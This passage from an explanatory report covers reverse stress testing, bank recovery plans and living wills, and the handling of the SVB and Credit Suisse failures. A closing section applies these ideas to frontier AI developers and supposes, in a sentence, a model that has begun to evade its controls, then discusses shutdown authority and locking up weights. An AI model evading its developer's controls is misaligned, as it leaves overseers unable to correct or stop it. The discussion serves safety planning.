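The target is a fall of 300 basis points, which the ECB set in its 2026 exercise. Many combinations produce it, such as u = 5 with r = 0, or u = 3 with r = 3. A combination that produces a larger fall is less likely than a scaled-down version that produces exactly 300, so the search can be limited to combinations that produce exactly 300.

Assume that both factors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that their correlation is 0.5, so they tend to rise together. The density then depends only on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a combination is from the expected outcome in standard deviations, allowing for correlation. Shocks that move together in the usual way count as closer than equally large shocks that move against each other. For these two factors, the formula is:

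distance² = (u² − ur + r²) / 0.75

The highest density is at the shortest distance. The table compares five ways to lose 300 basis points:

| u | r | Distance | Density compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 0.00 | 5.77 | 0.002% |
| 4.00 | 1.50 | 4.04 | 11% |
| **3.16** | **2.76** | **3.44** | **100%** |
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.46 | 92% |
| 2.00 | 4.50 | 4.51 | 1.4% |

A sensitivity test that raised only unemployment would produce the scenario in the first row, which has a density about 46,000 times lower than the most plausible combination.

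With more factors, a formula is quicker than trial and error. It uses these symbols:

- x is the list of shocks, here (u, r).
- a is the list of losses per unit of shock, here (60, 40).
- a'x is the total loss. The mark ' means that each item in a multiplies the matching item in x, and the results are added up.
- S is the covariance matrix, a grid that holds the variance of each factor and the covariance of each pair. Here it has 1s on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere.
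- L is the target loss, here 300.

The squared distance is x'S⁻¹x, where S⁻¹ is the inverse of S. The task is to make this as small as possible while keeping a'x = L. At the best point, a small step that leaves the loss at L can't shorten the distance, and this requires S⁻¹x to be a multiple of a. Calling the multiple k gives x = kSa. Putting this into a'x = L gives k = L / (a'Sa), so the most plausible scenario and its distance are:

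x* = S a L / (a'S a)

distance = L / √(a'S a)

Glasserman, Kang and Kang (2013), in *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood*, give the same solution in a slightly more general form. For the bank, the arithmetic is:

S a = (60 + 0.5 × 40, 0.5 × 60 + 40) = (80, 70)

a'S a = 60 × 80 + 40 × 70 = 7,600

x* = (80, 70) × 300 / 7,600 = (3.16, 2.76)

distance = 300 / √7,600 = 3.44

In the formula, S a is the covariance of each factor with the loss, so a factor moves in the scenario if it tends to move when the bank loses money, even if it causes no loss itself. The square root of a'S a is the standard deviation of the loss, about 87 basis points. A loss of 300 basis points is 3.44 standard deviations, and a normally distributed loss exceeds its average by that much about once in 3,450 years. This is the chance of losing at least 300 basis points through any combination of the two shocks,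 not the chance of the particular scenario.

### How far to trust the probability

The next table changes the assumptions one or two at a time. The Student t distribution resembles the bell curve in ordinary years but has fatter tails, so extreme years are more common. The version used here has 4 degrees of freedom (fewer means fatter tails) and the same variance as the normal distribution.

| Assumptions | u | r | Yearly chance of losing at least 300 |
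|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, correlation 0 | 3.46 | 2.31 | 1 in 63,000 |
| Normal, correlation 0.5 | 3.16 | 2.76 | 1 in 3,450 |
| Student t, correlation 0 | 3.46 | 2.31 | 1 in 480 |
| Student t, correlation 0.5 | 3.16 | 2.76 | 1 in 240 |
| Normal, correlation 0.5, both shocks twice as variable | 3.16 | 2.76 | 1 in 23 |

(The last row gives u and r in the original standard deviations.)

The unemployment shock changes by about a tenth and the interest rate shock by a fifth, while the probability changes by a factor of about 2,700. Hurlin and colleagues prove that switching from a normal to a Student t distribution never changes the scenario if the covariance structure stays the same. Both densities fall as the same measure of distance rises, so the closest combination of shocks is the most likely under either distribution.

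Doubling the standard deviations is a small change compared with the gap Haldane found between the calm decade before 2007 and the long record. A bank that used data only from the calm decade could have found a sensible scenario but greatly underestimated its probability.

However, the scenario changes if the correlation is negative, as it may be if central banks usually cut interest rates when unemployment rises. At −0.5, the scenario becomes u = 4.29 with r = 1.07, and the chance falls to about 1 in 140 million. Choosing the sign of the correlation means taking a view on which type of recession is coming, so staff should make that choice openly before they run the calculation.

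Hurlin and colleagues also give each scenario a plausibility score, which is easy to misread. The score is the chance of a shock at least as far from the expected outcome as the scenario, in any direction, so it includes booms. In the bank's example, if the factors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the score is about 0.27%, roughly nine times the chance of the loss. The score also depends on the number of factors. If the bank added eight factors unrelated to its losses or to the first two factors, the score would rise to about 30%, even though the scenario, its distance from the expected outcome and the chance of the loss would stay the same.

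### The worst loss at a given distance

In *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) reversed the problem by fixing the distance and searching for the largest loss within it. Earlier researchers had instead searched a region with a fixed probability, such as 95%, but their results had the same dependence on the number of factors. In one example, two managers held the same bonds, but the one who described interest rates with 310 factors found a worst loss 1.4 times as large as the one who used 150.

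When losses are proportional to shocks, as in the bank's example, both questions lead to the same scenarios. Within a distance of 3.44 the worst loss is 300 basis points, and within a distance of 3 it is 262. Real losses are rarely that simple, and Breuer and colleagues' main test shows how much this matters. They modelled portfolios of 100 loans worth €1 million in total, in euros or Swiss francs, to stronger or weaker borrowers. They compared a hand-picked scenario, in which the economy shrinks by 3%, with the worst scenario at the same distance of 5.42:

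| Portfolio | Expected profit (€) | Economy shrinks by 3% (€) | Worst case at the same distance (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franc loans, weaker borrowers | 16,001 | 15,950 | −98,101 |
| Franc loans, stronger borrowers | 15,999 | 15,870 | −95,591 |
| Euro loans, weaker borrowers | 16,000 | 14,249 | 13,291 |
| Euro loans, stronger borrowers | 16,000 | 15,811 | 15,626 |

The recession hardly affects the franc loans, even though it looks extreme. The danger to them is a rise in the franc, which increases what borrowers owe in euros until many can't pay. In the worst case, the expected result on loans to the weaker borrowers is about €114,000 lower, which is more than 11% of the portfolio, compared with regulatory capital of 8%.

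For the stronger borrowers, even the direction of the worst case depends on the distance. Within a distance of 4, the worst case is a fall in the franc, which lowers the euro value of the bank's margin on the loans and reduces the profit to €13,859. Within a distance of 6, it is a rise in the franc, which produces a loss of €135,203. A tester who scaled up the milder scenario would have tested a larger fall in the franc and missed this loss.

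Breuer and colleagues also measured how much of a loss each factor would cause alone. In the bank's example, unemployment causes 63% of the loss and interest rates cause the other 37%. For the franc loans to weaker borrowers, in the worst case within a distance of 4, the exchange rate alone caused 65% of the loss, and the separate effects of the other factors added up to less than 1%. The remaining third or so arose only when the factors moved together, so separate sensitivity tests would have missed it.

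Their last result is useful even to a bank that writes its scenarios by hand. A scenario often fixes one or two factors and leaves the rest unchanged. Breuer and colleagues prove that the most plausible choice is to set each remaining factor to its expected value given the fixed ones. If the invented bank tests u = 3 and leaves interest rates unchanged, the distance is 3.46 and the loss is 180. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected interest rate shock is 1.5. Including it makes the scenario more plausible, by reducing the distance to 3, and more severe, by raising the loss to 240.

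Sparviero and Viola (2025), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, apply the same idea to investment portfolios. They start from a shock to one type of asset, such as a 30% fall in US shares, and calculate the most likely moves in the others. This is closer to completing an ordinary stress scenario than to working back from a failure, despite the paper's title. One version of their method averages over past days when the first asset had a similar return, so it doesn't assume a normal distribution. When they tested the method on real market data, they found that the simulated scenarios made economic sense.

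The method first spreads the shock evenly over the stress period. A 30% fall over 20 trading days becomes a fall of about 1.8% a day, and the historical record contains many such days. But most of them were ordinary bad days, and other assets may behave differently during a crash.

### When there are few extreme days to learn from

Normal and Student t distributions both assume that shocks spread out symmetrically around the expected outcome. McNeil and Smith (2012) relaxed this assumption. *Stressing Dynamic Loss Models* (Kroell, Pesenti and Jaimungal, 2023) describes McNeil and Smith's method as a search for the likely event that leaves a firm least solvent, which is close to Breuer and colleagues' question. McNeil and Smith measured plausibility by half-space depth, according to *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas* (Zhou and Nolde, 2024). In a two-factor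 model, each combination of shocks is a point, and its depth is the smallest probability that a straight line through the point can cut off on one side. Depth is high near the middle of the distribution and low far from it.

Glasserman and colleagues work more directly from the data, averaging the shocks on all past days with a loss of at least L. This average overshoots the most likely scenario, which only just reaches L, because it includes days with losses well above L. For fat-tailed data, they correct for this by multiplying the average by (ν − 1) / ν, where ν is the degrees of freedom. Market data often fit a ν of 5 to 7, which gives a multiplier of 0.80 to 0.86.

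In the invented bank's example, with 4 degrees of freedom, the average loss among years that lose at least 300 basis points is about 411. Multiplying 411 by 3/4 gives 308, close to the target. The correction becomes exact only as L gets very large.

Finding enough such days is difficult. Glasserman and colleagues draw a region around their estimate to show its uncertainty. They also used this approach to check a ranking of companies by how much they would lose in a market-wide crisis. The top 50 were roughly equal, so the data could not support an order among them.

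Zhou and Nolde simulated data to measure how large the errors can be. In their first simulation, two factors followed a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, much like the bank's example. Each of the 500 samples had 3,000 observations, and only about 30 of those exceeded the target loss. Glasserman and colleagues' method was right on average, but its typical error was about 8% for one factor and 13% for the other.

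Zhou and Nolde's own method had typical errors of about 2% and 5%. It uses all 3,000 observations to fit a copula, which describes how factors move together, leaving each factor's individual behaviour to be modelled separately. No single standard copula is likely to fit many factors, so they built a vine copula, which combines copulas that each link two factors. In a second simulation, modelled on a bank's portfolio of four currencies, the older method overestimated the moves in the pound and the Australian dollar by an average of 31% and 50%. For the best of their vine copula estimates, the figures were about 2% and 3%.

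The second comparison favours the new method, because Zhou and Nolde generated the data from a vine copula. They also applied both methods to three real currency portfolios, but nobody knows the true most likely scenario for those. In the first simulation, only about half of the scenarios estimated by each method produced the target loss. A bank should therefore run the scenario through its full loss model and make it somewhat more severe if the loss falls short of the target.

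If the target loss is larger than any in the record, there are no past days with such a loss to average. Deo (2026), in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, instead uses a result from probability theory that, as the target grows, nearly all the outcomes that reach it cluster around the most likely ones. Deo's method stretches ordinary observations so as to preserve this pattern, then keeps those that exceed the target. It multiplies the largest factor in each observation by a chosen number and smaller factors by less. With a multiple of 2, shocks of 7 and 1 become 14 and about 1.26.

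Deo tested the method on a simulated network of 30 reinsurers, with a target loss that only one outcome in 1,000 would exceed. A sample of 1,000 observations contains about one such outcome, but the stretched sample contained about 50, and their losses closely matched the true distribution of large losses. For comparison, Deo used a normal copula with the correct distribution for each factor. About 100 of its 100,000 draws should have exceeded the target, but none did. Similar results for a simulated network of 30 banks support the method, but Deo did not test it on real losses. The theory also assumes that each factor has thinner tails than the Student t, whereas Glasserman and colleagues consider fat tails more typical of financial data.

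### When several routes are almost as likely

One of Zhou and Nolde's real portfolios held five currencies. For most of the period from 2008 to 2020, its large losses came when the exchange rates for the Canadian and Australian dollars rose, but around the start of 2016, and again from March 2020, they came when those rates fell.

Glasserman and colleagues' method averaged the two patterns when all the days were pooled, and the resulting scenario produced a loss below the target. The vine copula produced a valid scenario for the more common pattern but missed the other. Zhou and Nolde solved this by sorting the days into two groups and finding a scenario for each, but this leaves even fewer extreme days in each group.

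Several routes can also be almost equally likely when there is only one pattern. For the invented bank, every mix from u = 2.7 with r = 3.5 to u = 3.6 with r = 2.1 loses 300 basis points and has at least half the density of the most plausible mix, u = 3.16 with r = 2.76. A report that gave only the most plausible mix would look far more precise than the calculation justifies.

Hurlin and colleagues therefore collect all the scenarios whose density is close enough to the highest. They run the search from many starting points, because a single search can stop at the best scenario nearby and miss a better one elsewhere. To get a list short enough for a committee, typically 5 to 12 scenarios, they begin with the most likely and keep adding the one that differs most from those already chosen. This prevents a bank from listing several versions of the same recession as separate routes to failure.

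Kroell and colleagues look for the smallest change to the whole probability model that would produce a stated bad result, such as a higher 1-in-10 loss, so they don't have to choose a scenario. If the invented bank's factors are normal and the required result is an average loss of 300 basis points, the smallest change moves the centre of the distribution to u = 3.16 and r = 2.76 and leaves its spread the same. They also apply the idea to an insurer whose claims arrive at random over a year. In the changed model, the rate and size of claims depend on the time of year and the losses so far. An insurer can simulate many bad years from this model and see when the trouble would become visible, which a single end-of-year scenario can't show. However, a board would find the output harder to discuss than a story.

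### Shocks that are not in the model

These methods can only return causes that someone has included in the model. A model of Northern Rock whose factors were unemployment, house prices and interest rates would have produced some kind of recession, because it could not represent lenders refusing to renew their loans to the bank. That answer would have had a distance and a probability attached, and might have looked more authoritative than a list written by staff.

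The bank could have added the share of lenders who leave as another factor. It would then have had to estimate that share's standard deviation and its correlations with the other factors from years in which hardly any lenders had left. It could have used expert guesses instead, but the result would then mostly reflect the experts' own view.

Hurlin and colleagues propose measuring geopolitical risk with an index that counts newspaper articles about wars, military tension and terrorism, and adding the index to the usual economic factors. For each level of tension, their framework finds the most plausible economic conditions that would push a bank below its capital threshold. This could show whether a moderate geopolitical crisis would be enough or would have to coincide with an implausibly deep recession. But the answer depends on how strongly defaults in each industry respond to the index.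 Hurlin and colleagues have not yet estimated those responses or tried the framework on a real portfolio.

A bank can still use the calculation to check scenarios its staff have written. If they propose u = 5 with r = 0, the calculation will show that a smaller rise in unemployment, combined with higher interest rates, is a much more plausible route to the same loss. They can then ask whether they had a reason to leave interest rates out. They may have one, because the correlation is estimated from past data and their scenario may describe a recession in which central banks cut rates.

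## Recovery plans and living wills

Once a firm knows how it could fail, it can plan how people would respond. A recovery plan sets out how the firm would restore itself after severe stress, while its managers are still in charge. A resolution plan, or living will, sets out how to wind up or restructure the failed firm without wider damage. By then a court or public authority has usually taken control, and nobody is trying to save the shareholders' money.

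### Recovery plans

To know when to start using its recovery plan, a bank picks indicators, such as its CET1 ratio or its cash, and sets a trigger for each. When an indicator reaches its trigger, senior managers have to meet, decide whether to act and tell the supervisor what they decided. The bank isn't usually obliged to do anything drastic.

Suppose the invented bank sets a trigger at a CET1 ratio of 9%. In the property slump, the ratio falls below 9% in year 2, when it is still above the 7% hurdle. In the run after the rival's closure, the ratio stays near 12% until the bank fails, so the bank also needs a trigger for cash. If it sets one at £9 billion of cash and saleable bonds, and withdrawals are spread evenly through each week, it reaches the trigger on day 10 and runs out of money on day 18.

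The plan then lists the options, with an estimate of what each would raise and how long it would take:

| Option | What it raises | Time needed | Help in the slump | Help in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop dividends | £0.2bn of capital | Days | Some | Almost none |
| Issue new shares | £1bn of capital | 2–3 months | If investors are willing | None |
| Sell the credit card business | £0.6bn of capital | 6–9 months | If a buyer has the money | None |
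| Borrow from the central bank against mortgages | £10bn of cash | 1–2 days, if arranged beforehand | None | A lot |

Only the last option could raise enough in the eight days between the trigger and the failure.

Under European Banking Authority guidelines, EU banks have to test their recovery options against at least three scenarios: one that hits the bank alone, one that hits the whole financial system and one that combines the two. Each has to be severe enough to bring the bank close to failure unless its recovery actions work in time. For the invented bank, these might be a huge internal fraud, the property slump, and a fraud discovered during a slump. The bank could probably sell its card business after a fraud, because its rivals would still have money, but in the other two scenarios they may be trying to sell businesses of their own. EU law forbids a bank to count on exceptional government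 support in its recovery plan.

### Living wills

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large banking groups to write living wills, which the Federal Reserve (2025) describes as strategies for an orderly resolution under bankruptcy. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks, has a separate rule for the insured bank inside each group, because bankruptcy law doesn't cover insured banks. Hill (2025), the FDIC's head, explains in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* that the Dodd-Frank plans concentrate on financial stability, while the FDIC's plans concentrate on the practical work of handling the failure.

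A resolution plan starts with the bank's critical functions. These are services, such as payments and access to deposits, whose sudden loss would hurt people outside the bank. Planners trace the staff, software, contracts and legal entities that each function needs. They might find that the invented bank's payments run on computers owned by a subsidiary that would close if the bank failed. The bank could then move the computers to another subsidiary or sign a contract that keeps them running. Finding such problems is the most useful part of the exercise, because the bank can fix them years before anything goes wrong.

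The plan also has to specify who would handle the failure. In bankruptcy, a judge applies known rules in public, and creditors can argue their case. This process is fair to creditors but slow, and a bank can lose its funding in a day. In official resolution, a public authority can take over a bank on a Friday night and transfer its deposits by Monday. The authority has more discretion than a judge, and taxpayers may be more exposed. Dodd-Frank lets the FDIC take over a whole financial group if bankruptcy would threaten the financial system. In the Brookings Institution's *The resolution of large regional banks and lessons learned with Martin Gruenberg* (2023), FDIC chairman Martin Gruenberg acknowledged that the agency had never used this power.

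Many of the largest banks plan for a "single point of entry", in which only the parent company fails and the subsidiaries that serve customers stay open. This plan requires long-term debt that can absorb losses. Suppose the invented bank has issued £4 billion of such bonds and then loses £5 billion of its £6 billion of capital. The authority cancels the old shares and converts the bonds into new shares, which is called a bail-in. The bank reopens with £5 billion of capital, equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets, and its former bondholders own it.

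Gruenberg's evidence for such debt came from two bank failures in 2008. Washington Mutual, with about $300 billion of assets, had enough unsecured debt to cover its losses, so bondholders bore them and the failure cost the deposit insurance fund nothing. IndyMac was a tenth of the size and had no such debt, and its failure cost the fund more than $12 billion. Two cases prove little, and Gruenberg said other differences between the banks also mattered.

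### The plans that regulators rejected

In August 2014 the FDIC's board found the living wills of 11 large banks not credible. The Federal Reserve did not join that formal finding, but it told the banks to fix the same faults. The banks had made unrealistic or poorly supported assumptions about how customers, trading partners and regulators would behave. They also had not simplified themselves enough to make an orderly failure possible.

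In April 2016 both agencies rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. JPMorgan, for example, couldn't adequately estimate how much cash its subsidiaries would need in a failure. All but Wells Fargo satisfied the agencies by the end of the year. The agencies then barred Wells Fargo from setting up foreign banking entities or buying non-bank businesses until it fixed its plan, which it did in 2017.

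The threat of rejection evidently made banks do work they had put off. But none of the five has failed since, so nobody knows whether their corrected plans would work.

### What the FDIC used in 2023

The three large regional banks that failed in spring 2023 were a harder test. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024) shows that the FDIC had expected to have up to 90 days for its final preparations. It had one day for Silicon Valley Bank and two for Signature Bank. For First Republic, it had 48 days of close monitoring and then four days to find a buyer.

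SVB had filed its first plan in December 2022. The FDIC was still reviewing it when the bank failed, and the division that handles the sale of failed banks got access only the day before. The plan didn't name possible buyers for the bank or its parts. It also gave no details of the bank's cash needs or how it would communicate in a crisis. Signature's first plan wasn't due until June 2023, three months after the bank failed. The FDIC had suspended the requirement in 2018, and without that pause SVB would have filed a plan in 2019 and Signature in 2021.

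The FDIC's own preparations were more useful. Its lawyers had drafted templates for a bridge bank, a temporary bank that the FDIC runs until it finds a buyer, and staff used them to quickly set up bridge banks for SVB and Signature. Gruenberg said the SVB and First Republic plans had provided useful basic information, but that he would have liked much more. He particularly wanted banks to have plans for keeping key staff and to be able to quickly fill an online data room where bidders could inspect their loans.

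A better plan from SVB wouldn't have settled the hardest decision of that weekend, which was whether to protect uninsured depositors. The FDIC at first intended to pay insured depositors in full and let uninsured depositors share any losses. Uninsured depositors at similar banks then began to withdraw their money, and on Sunday the authorities used an emergency exception to protect every depositor at SVB and Signature. The danger was that SVB's failure made depositors doubt other banks, which a plan for SVB alone was unlikely to cover.

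The bridge banks also lost deposits and value after they opened, which Hill compares to a "melting ice cube". He concludes that planners should aim for a sale over the weekend and treat a bridge bank as the fallback. The sale of First Republic supports this conclusion, since the FDIC had time to hold an auction and sold the bank to JPMorgan without the emergency exception. But the FDIC may not find a buyer, and the larger the failed bank, the fewer firms can afford it.

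### Why Switzerland didn't use the Credit Suisse plan

Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two global banks, had a much more developed plan. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had given the bank full marks for resolution planning just months before its rescue, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023).

Years of scandals and losses had worn down customers' trust in Credit Suisse. In October 2022 they withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day. The bank survived because it had about 230 billion francs of easily sold assets, but a second run began on 15 March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. That weekend UBS, Switzerland's other global bank, agreed to buy Credit Suisse.

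FINMA (2023) says that the bank already couldn't carry out some of the measures in its recovery plan as planned, even though FINMA had reviewed and approved them. From summer 2022, FINMA had also pressed the bank to prepare to sell parts of its business, and later the whole bank.

The resolution plan for Credit Suisse was a bail-in through a single point of entry. *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules internationally, estimates that the bank would have reopened under this plan with a CET1 ratio of about 44%. But Credit Suisse already met its capital requirements when customers fled, and the Swiss authorities doubted that more capital would bring them back.

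They had other reasons for caution. US investors held some of the bonds, and converting them might have broken US securities law. Nobody knew how markets would react to the first bail-in of a global bank. Switzerland also had no permanent law allowing the state to guarantee large loans to a bank in resolution, but this can't explain the choice of a sale. The Expert Group on Banking Stability's *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023) points out that a bail-in, public ownership and a merger would all have needed such support under emergency law.

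The merger's advantage was that on Monday customers would have accounts at a bank they trusted. To make it work, the Swiss National Bank offered up to 250 billion francs of loans, and the government guaranteed 100 billion of them and promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets. UBS gave up the loss guarantee within five months, and the state earned about 200 million francs in fees on its guarantees. But the rescue left Switzerland with a single, even larger global bank that no other Swiss bank could buy.

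The preparations gave the authorities an alternative if the talks failed, because regulators in several countries had valued the bank, worked through legal problems and drafted the documents. FINMA says it would have started the bail-in that Sunday if there had been no merger. But *Lessons from the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), from the Swiss Parliament's inquiry, says it remains unclear which fallback the authorities would have chosen, and that the rules weren't designed for a crisis of confidence.

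The FSB takes the existence of a workable alternative as evidence that the international framework is sound. But the FSB was judging its own standards, and the Expert Group left open whether the plan could have worked. The case does show that a plan with one strategy can be ready to use and still be poorly suited to the failure that occurs. FINMA has since said that it will add faster runs and more crisis scenarios to its planning. According to FINMA's *Recovery and resolution*, Switzerland's large domestic banks must also prepare a way to leave the market while still solvent.

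### The rules in 2026

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery plan | Guidance for the largest banks; one regulator proposed in 2025 to withdraw its version | Banks write one for the PRA | Banks write one for their supervisor |
| Who writes the resolution plan | The bank | The Bank of England | A resolution authority, such as the Single Resolution Board for the largest euro area banks |
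| Usual route for a large bank | Bankruptcy for the parent company, with FDIC takeover in reserve | Resolution by the Bank of England | Resolution by the authority |
| Recent change | The FDIC proposes to cut its own planning rule | Smaller banks have had to plan for a solvent exit since October 2025 | Lawmakers agreed in 2025 to bring more small and medium-sized banks into resolution |

The US is moving in the opposite direction from Switzerland. In 2025 the FDIC stopped requiring banks to invent a detailed failure scenario. Freshfields' *FDIC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Bank Resolution Planning Requirements* (2026) describes a June 2026 proposal to make that change permanent, end judgements about whether a plan is credible, and exempt banks with less than $100 billion of assets. The exemption would remove 16 of the 48 banks the rule now covers. The FDIC has also excused every bank from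 filing under this rule in October 2026 and in 2027.

Hill argues that in a real failure the FDIC needs current lists of staff, systems and deposits more than a long narrative about a hypothetical failure. SVB's failure supports this, because nearly everything the FDIC lacked would have been useful whatever the cause. Credit Suisse had the information, but its authorities still had to decide whether a bail-in was the right response to a loss of trust, and scenarios help with that decision.

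The FDIC's proposal would also end compulsory testing, weakening the part of planning that Hill values most. In 2025 he wanted planning to rely more on tests of what banks can actually do. Under the proposal, a bank that volunteered for a test of its data room and passed would get 0.5 basis points off its insurance premium rate, which is $5 million a year for a bank that pays premiums on $100 billion.

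The Dodd-Frank living wills continue for now. The FDIC's *Agencies Publish Resolution Plan Feedback Letters* (2026) reports that regulators found no shortcomings in the plans of the eight largest US banks and 56 foreign ones. Sanneh's *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* (2026) reports that in September they questioned whether American Express's plan was feasible but found no formal deficiency in any of 15 plans. *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters* says the FDIC expects to discuss changes to this process with the Federal Reserve as well.

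### Two ways for an AI developer to fail

A frontier AI developer could become insolvent while its models still work well. It could also be well funded but find that it can no longer run its models safely, perhaps because one has begun to evade its controls. A bank's living will deals with something like the first failure. The second needs almost the opposite response, because keeping the service running would be dangerous.

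Published work covers parts of the problem. Bankruptcy lawyers have written about who owns an AI company's assets, and safety advocates have argued about voluntary shutdown. The table below is an inference from bank planning, not a published proposal. Model weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

| | Insolvent, but the models are safe | Solvent, but the models are unsafe |
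|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Keep running them, then sell or license them | Lock them up and account for every copy |
| Customers | Continue the service until they can move | Switch them at once to a safe older model, another supplier or manual work |
| Safety staff and records | Keep both until a buyer takes over | Keep both to find the fault and warn other developers |
| Computing contracts | Keep what the service needs and drop the rest | Keep paying, with little revenue |
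| Who decides | The directors, then a court | Someone who can stop the models without investors' consent |

### If the developer is insolvent

Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) finds almost no cases to guide courts on AI bankruptcies. A bankrupt company can normally sell its assets free of old debts, but an AI developer may not own everything its model needs. It may license data and software and run the model on rented computers.

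An AI developer could lose the right to use software its service depends on just by entering bankruptcy. According to Morgan Lewis, a company often can't transfer a non-exclusive licence for intellectual property without the owner's consent, even in bankruptcy. In some US courts, a company that couldn't transfer such a licence can't keep it either, even if it doesn't intend to sell. Those courts include the ones covering California and Delaware, where an AI developer might well file. By analogy with critical functions in banking, a developer should list every such licence in its plan and get the owners' consent beforehand.

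Customer data may also be hard to sell. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* notes that privacy laws may limit a buyer to the purposes the company disclosed when it collected the data. Those purposes almost certainly did not include training a competitor's model.

The buyer's identity matters more for model weights than for a loan book. A court will usually favour the highest bid, but the highest bidder could plan to remove the safeguards or be unable to protect the weights from theft. In a partial precedent from 1986, the US Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy trustee couldn't abandon a site contaminated with waste oil in breach of state laws protecting the public from identified hazards. It is unknown whether a court would restrict a sale of weights on similar grounds. A developer could reduce the risk by agreeing with its lenders on conditions for any sale while it still has bargaining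 power.

An AI developer's failure could also hurt people who never used its models. Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had promised to spend more than $1 trillion. Lenders had accepted AI chips as security for billions of dollars of loans, so a fall in demand for chips could reduce the value of that security. The economist Daleep Singh expected wide knock-on effects if OpenAI failed but doubted that the government would rescue it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said that the company should fail if it made mistakes it couldn't fix, and that the economy would be fine. Their disagreement about the damage is a reason to estimate it before a crisis.

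### If the models are unsafe

Suppose a developer has $24 billion in cash and $5 billion a month in revenue. It pays $4 billion a month for computing under long-term contracts and $1 billion for everything else. If it switches off all its models and loses all its revenue, it runs out of cash in less than five months. If it can safely go back to an older model that keeps half its revenue, it loses $2.5 billion a month and its cash lasts almost ten months.

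A safety failure can quickly make an AI developer insolvent. Bankruptcy would let the developer drop its computing contracts, leaving the suppliers to claim damages alongside other creditors. But it would also bring in creditors who wanted to sell the model's weights, just after the company had found them too dangerous to use. A clause that lets the developer suspend or resell computing capacity after a safety finding would give it time without that risk. Suppliers would charge for the clause, and their price would show the cost of keeping the option to stop.

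The invented developer could also set aside $1 billion, about 4% of its cash. This would cover two years of a 300-person team at $1 million per person a year and secure storage at $200 million a year. If the developer put the money in an independent trust long before any trouble, creditors would find it harder to claim than if the developer moved it in the final weeks. The trust could also hold the safety records and pay staff enough to turn down offers from rivals.

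Deleting every copy of a dangerous model's weights would prevent theft and misuse, but investigators might then never learn what went wrong, and another developer could repeat the mistake. Keeping one encrypted copy, with the keys divided among several organisations, looks like a reasonable compromise. Companies that depend on a supplier's software sometimes have a third party hold the code and release it to them if the supplier fails. A developer that offered this for its weights would need an exception for safety shutdowns, because otherwise customers would receive the dangerous model.

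Somebody also needs the authority to halt operations. Public officials can close a bank against its directors' wishes. The policy group ARI (2026) says the US administration is regularly blocking releases of frontier AI models on criteria it hasn't specified. But an official who can block a release may not be ready to withdraw a model that hospitals and power companies already use, which is harder.

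The essay *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that a company should close voluntarily because it doesn't know how to make its technology safe. The main hope is that such a costly step would persuade governments and competitors to take the danger seriously. People who replied objected that shareholders might sue, rivals might hire the staff and take the customers, and the government might demand the weights for national security. One suggested that companies planning to sell shares to the public should first protect their right to shut down. Another proposed that a company stop training larger models but keep selling the ones it has, which would avoid most of the financial damage but works only if the existing models are safe.

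Legal authority alone may also not be enough. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. A board that tried to shut its company down, which OpenAI's board did not, could meet the same resistance. A plan should therefore name the people who would carry out a shutdown order, including those at the cloud companies that hold copies of the weights, and have them rehearse it.

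A catastrophe could cause both failures at once, leaving a developer with unsafe models and claims for damages far larger than its assets. A proposal in Lawfare, a law and policy publication, would make frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them couldn't pay for. It borrows from US state schemes in which surviving insurers cover the policyholders of a failed one. Joint liability would give each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But if the rivals had built similar models, the same fault could stop their revenue just when they had to pay their share of the damages.

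## Who sets the test, and how firms game it

SVB wrote and ran its own tests, so its managers could improve the results by changing the assumptions. A supervisor can instead set the scenario, run the calculation, or do both. This makes it harder for a firm to produce a flattering result, but the test then uses less of what the firm knows about itself.

### Three ways to divide the work

| Who does what | Examples | What the test can reveal | What a firm can still hide |
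|---|---|---|---|
| The firm writes the scenario and runs it | SVB's own tests; the ECB's 2026 exercise | Weaknesses peculiar to the firm, and whether its managers understand them | The scenario it chose not to write, and any convenient assumption |
| The supervisor writes the scenario and the firm runs it | The main UK and EU tests; Lloyd's disaster scenarios | How different firms would fare in the same event, and whether they can work out their own losses | A model that produces small losses |
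| The supervisor does both | The Federal Reserve's annual test | Losses on a common scale, whatever the firm thinks of its own loans | Risks missing from the supervisor's model or data, and holdings changed for the test date |

The invented bank's staff can find out that its landlords share a few tenants, but a supervisor who tests dozens of banks probably won't. In *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Federal Reserve acknowledges that its 21 models, which use up to 17 filings a year from each bank, aren't designed to capture every peculiarity of a firm. The models also assume that a bank's balance sheet stays the same throughout the test, so that no bank can pass by planning to "shrink to health".

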